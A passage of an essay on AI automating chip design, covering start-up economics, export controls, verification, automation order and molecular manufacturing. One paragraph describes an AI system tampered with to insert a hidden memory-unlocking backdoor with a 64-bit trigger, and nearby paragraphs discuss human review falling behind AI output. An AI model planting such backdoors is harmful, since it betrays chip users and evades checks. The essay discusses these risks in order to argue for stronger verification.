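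Architect Labs, the start-up behind Redwood, hopes to build a business on this. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M to let any company design its own AI chip* describes its aim as a "designless" industry, in which a customer brings a workload and gets a chip to suit it. Companies such as Nvidia already design chips without owning factories, and Architect Labs wants its customers to need no chip designers either. It would compete with Broadcom and Marvell, which together earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Nobody has independently confirmed its claim that semiconductor companies already use its system.

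Large companies can already save a lot by designing their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Much of that gap is Nvidia's profit, because the estimate compares what Google pays to have its chips made with the price customers pay for Nvidia's. The savings alone don't guarantee success. SemiAnalysis points out that Meta and Microsoft have struggled with their own chips for longer than OpenAI has worked on its Jalapeño chip.

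Software has been another obstacle to new chips, because many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. SemiAnalysis argues that AI could remove much of the advantage this gives Nvidia. OpenAI's coding agent wrote routines that let Jalapeño run DeepSeek's models, without help from the engineers who normally write such code. If other companies can do the same, new chips will no longer need years of software work before customers can use them, and that may increase competition more than faster circuit design would.

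AI may also favour companies that can afford a lot of it. Huxiu's interviewees say the chipmaker ADI pays ChipAgents $5 million a year plus token charges, and they expect the token bill to grow from less than $5 million to around $20 million. That would be about as much as ADI spends with one of the big EDA companies. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens receive more than 90% of the world's spending on EDA tools, and a newcomer with an AI designer would still need those tools for sign-off.

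More designers would also compete for the same wafers. A factory with space for one new customer can charge more when ten want it than when two do. Cheaper design could therefore move profits and bargaining power from chip designers to TSMC, ASML and the memory companies. Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about political power. They expect a rapid improvement in software to concentrate power among whoever owns the most AI chips, probably in the United States. If progress also depended on chip technology, they expect Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have more influence. If it depended on building factories quickly, they think China and the Gulf states could have an advantage.

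### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and also controls some of the equipment used to make them. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the rules left a 23.6-fold performance gap between restricted and permitted chips, and that recent changes would shrink it to 3.54-fold. Smugglers have weakened the restrictions further. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

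If most design skill were in an AI model, it would be harder to control than chips, because a model's weights are a file that a thief can copy or a developer can publish. By contrast, a machine for printing the finest chip patterns can weigh 165 tons and needs regular service from its maker. The US government restricted sales of chip-design (EDA) software to China from May until July 2025. Such restrictions would achieve less if Chinese companies could use AI to write their own tools, although engineers would take years to trust those tools as much as the existing ones.

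A country that copied design skill would still need advanced factories to make the best chips. A design for TSMC's newest process is useless in a factory that can't print such fine patterns, so Chinese designers would need to redo the work for their own factories. AI could make that redesign much cheaper. It could also help them get more from older processes, and judging by Dally's figures, good design can make up for a large disadvantage in manufacturing. But foreign designers could use the same methods on better processes, so the manufacturing gap would remain.

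China's main problem may be making enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has only 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips has been improving by 24% a year, compared with 13% for other countries' chips. Nvidia's B200 still has almost twice the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C. If AI spreads design skill widely, controls on manufacturing equipment and memory will probably matter more than controls on design software.

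Cheaper computing would also affect AI regulation. Several governments impose requirements on models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing. If the same money bought twice as much computing, more developers would exceed it, and regulators would have to supervise them all or raise the threshold.

### Whether people can check the designs

Engineers can check a design they didn't write, but AI may produce designs faster than they can read them in full. If an AI system wrote 50,000 lines of RTL overnight and an engineer could review 100 lines an hour, she would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Review would also take up a larger share of the project as AI shortened the other work. With 16 months of design and two months of review, review takes 11% of the time. If AI cut design to one month, review would take two-thirds of the time, and managers would be under pressure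 to drop it.

Engineers can avoid much of this reading by checking properties of the design instead of its code. Jason Hickey, for example, read the statements that his agents had proved but not the proofs. Engineers can also compare a new circuit with an older, trusted version, or have a team that hasn't seen the design write tests from the specification. That team is less likely to repeat the designer's misreading of the specification.

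A deliberate fault is harder to find than an accidental one. For example, someone could tamper with an AI system so that it adds a circuit that unlocks the chip's memory when a particular 64-bit number arrives. A tester trying a billion random numbers a second would need almost 300 years on average to find that number. Proof software could find the circuit quickly, but only if an engineer had used it to check whether the memory could be unlocked in any unintended way. Proving the RTL correct isn't enough, because the factory or a supplier could also add such a circuit after the checks.

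People can probably keep checking AI-designed chips if they decide early what a chip must never do and keep the design simple enough for software to prove that the chip won't do it. They would have less success checking architecture. Companies that let AI design the chips it will run on have a particular reason to use independent checks, since one unnoticed fault could affect every model that runs on those chips.

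### Whether the order of fields matters

In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar argue that the world will look very different depending on which fields AI takes over first. In one of their examples, AI improves human coordination and manufacturing first. People use these narrower systems to agree on limits for more powerful AI, and a large coalition becomes strong enough to enforce those limits. In another, AI changes culture and AI research first, and new ideologies lead governments to regulate or nationalise the laboratories. They don't describe a case where hardware design comes first.

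A lead in chip design would have to be long to make much difference to computing power. On Jalapeño's schedule, if AI took over chip design six months before it took over AI research, hardly any of the better chips would be in use by the time it took over AI research. With a three-year lead, data centres could be full of them.

It's unclear whether a long lead would make AI safer. Hardware progress is fairly visible, because companies have to order equipment, build factories and connect power, so governments would have time to respond. Many companies and countries would also be involved. But more and better chips would let more AI researchers run at once when AI research was automated, which could make the software loop faster and more sudden.

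AI will probably take over software research before chip technology. Davidson and colleagues expect this order because AI laboratories can record their own work and test the results on their own computers. In chip companies, much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices, and important experiments need a factory. Hardware would then matter mainly because it could limit software progress or allow it to continue.

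The order in which tasks within chip design improve may matter more than the order in which whole fields do. If AI becomes good at writing circuits before anyone can check them well, companies may release chips that nobody understands. If checking improves first, they can use AI designs with much less risk. A company or government can influence this order by paying for better proof tools and independent tests, but nobody can do much to make chip design overtake software. Kulveit and Hadshar similarly suggested that speeding up some areas relative to others could be very valuable. They doubted that anyone could forecast the order, so they also recommended becoming good at correcting course.

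### What molecular manufacturing would add

If Drexler's molecular machines could make computers, manufacturing would no longer need today's chip factories, and F in the formula could become very small. If a desktop factory could also copy itself once a week, one factory could become about a million in 20 weeks. Design would then be the slowest step, so faster design would speed up almost the whole process. Such cheap production could also make it much easier to build weapons in large numbers.

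Davidson and colleagues use living things to argue that very fast growth is physically possible. A population of fruit flies, including their brains, can double in days. They add that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a computer chip can, so a machine that makes useful computers might take longer to copy itself.

Critics such as Smalley doubted that the necessary machines could exist. Even if a factory worked, its copies couldn't multiply for long without a lot of raw materials, energy and cooling.

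Early machines that place individual atoms would change little. A cube of silicon 10 nanometres on a side contains about 50,000 atoms, so a machine that placed one atom a second would need 14 hours to build it. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Early machines might make a few valuable parts, such as very precise sensors or microscope tips, but chip designers would still send their designs to TSMC.
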